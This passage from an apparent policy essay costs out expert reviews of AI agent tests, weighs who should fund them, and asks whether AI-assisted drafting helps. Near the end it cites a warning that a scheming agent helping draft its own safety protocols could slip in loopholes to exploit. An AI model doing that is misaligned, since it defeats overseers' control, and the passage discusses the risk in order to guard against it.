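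### Who pays, and who has the expertise?

Constant review gets more expensive as models improve. Suppose the editors add 50 tasks at each review, each as long as the time horizon that triggered it, and two specialists attempt every task. A review at a horizon of h hours then takes:

2 × 50 × h = 100h hours of specialist work

The reviews at 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours would take 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 hours, or 3,000 in total. The next review, at 32 hours, would take 3,200 hours, more than all the earlier ones combined. At an assumed $300 an hour, it would cost $960,000.

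If 10,000 shops shared this cost, each would pay $96. Five frontier developers would pay $192,000 each, which they could easily afford. But three more doublings would multiply the cost by eight, and the editors might struggle to find enough specialists long before then. They would then have to use fewer long tasks or rely on other evidence.

The source of the money also matters. If developers fund the editors directly, they can threaten to stop when they dislike a test. A compulsory levy or public funding would weaken that threat. Insurers could also pay. According to Trout and colleagues, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing new fire hazards. The organisation has since outgrown their funding. Insurers would have a similar reason to pay for tests of the shop's agent, because they would cover its mistakes. For disasters too large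 for ordinary policies, Trout and colleagues suggest special institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Its members would share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to want good tests for the others.

Expertise may be harder to obtain than money. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the standards process. Another compared well-paid industry representatives, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts, who struggle to find five hours. The interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South.

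Berkeley's agent profile warns that managing the risks of agents takes even more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI, PPC Land reports. The shop can't do this work itself, so its supplier should produce the evidence, and the shop should only need to check that a reviewer has accepted it.

People who understand models have to design the tests, but deciding how many violations to tolerate doesn't require a specialist. That decision depends on risk tolerance, and the shop's customers are as entitled to an opinion on it as the developer's engineers. A framework could give the two decisions to different groups, so that companies' experts can contribute to the tests without setting the limit.

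### Would AI-assisted drafting and testing help?

AI can already take over some of the work. NIST told people commenting on the TEVV-Athlon draft that its staff might use AI to help summarise or analyse the comments. AI did more in ErnestScribbler's check of METR's trend, where it wrote practically all the code. Analysis like this could help outsiders find errors in a test before the editors adopt it. AI could also search the annex for contradictions, or generate thousands of variations on a task so that a model can't rely on having seen it before.

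AI can't remove the largest cost in the calculation above, because a time horizon is defined by how long people take to complete tasks. AI also seems less useful for deciding what to test. In METR's November exercise, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and reviewers need similar judgement to decide whether a developer's evidence is convincing.

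Using AI also creates new risks. An editor who asks a commercial model to improve a secret test may reveal the test to the company whose models will take it. Interested parties could use AI to flood a consultation with plausible comments, and editors who summarised them with AI might mistake the volume for broad support. The Berkeley agent profile describes the risk that a scheming agent helping to draft its own safety protocols could subtly promote policies with loopholes it can exploit.

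The editors can reduce these risks by disclosing where they used AI, running it on their own computers for secret material, and having one developer's model check the work of another's. They could let AI propose new tests freely, since an extra test mostly just takes time, but have people decide when to remove one, since removing it could create a loophole for a misaligned model.
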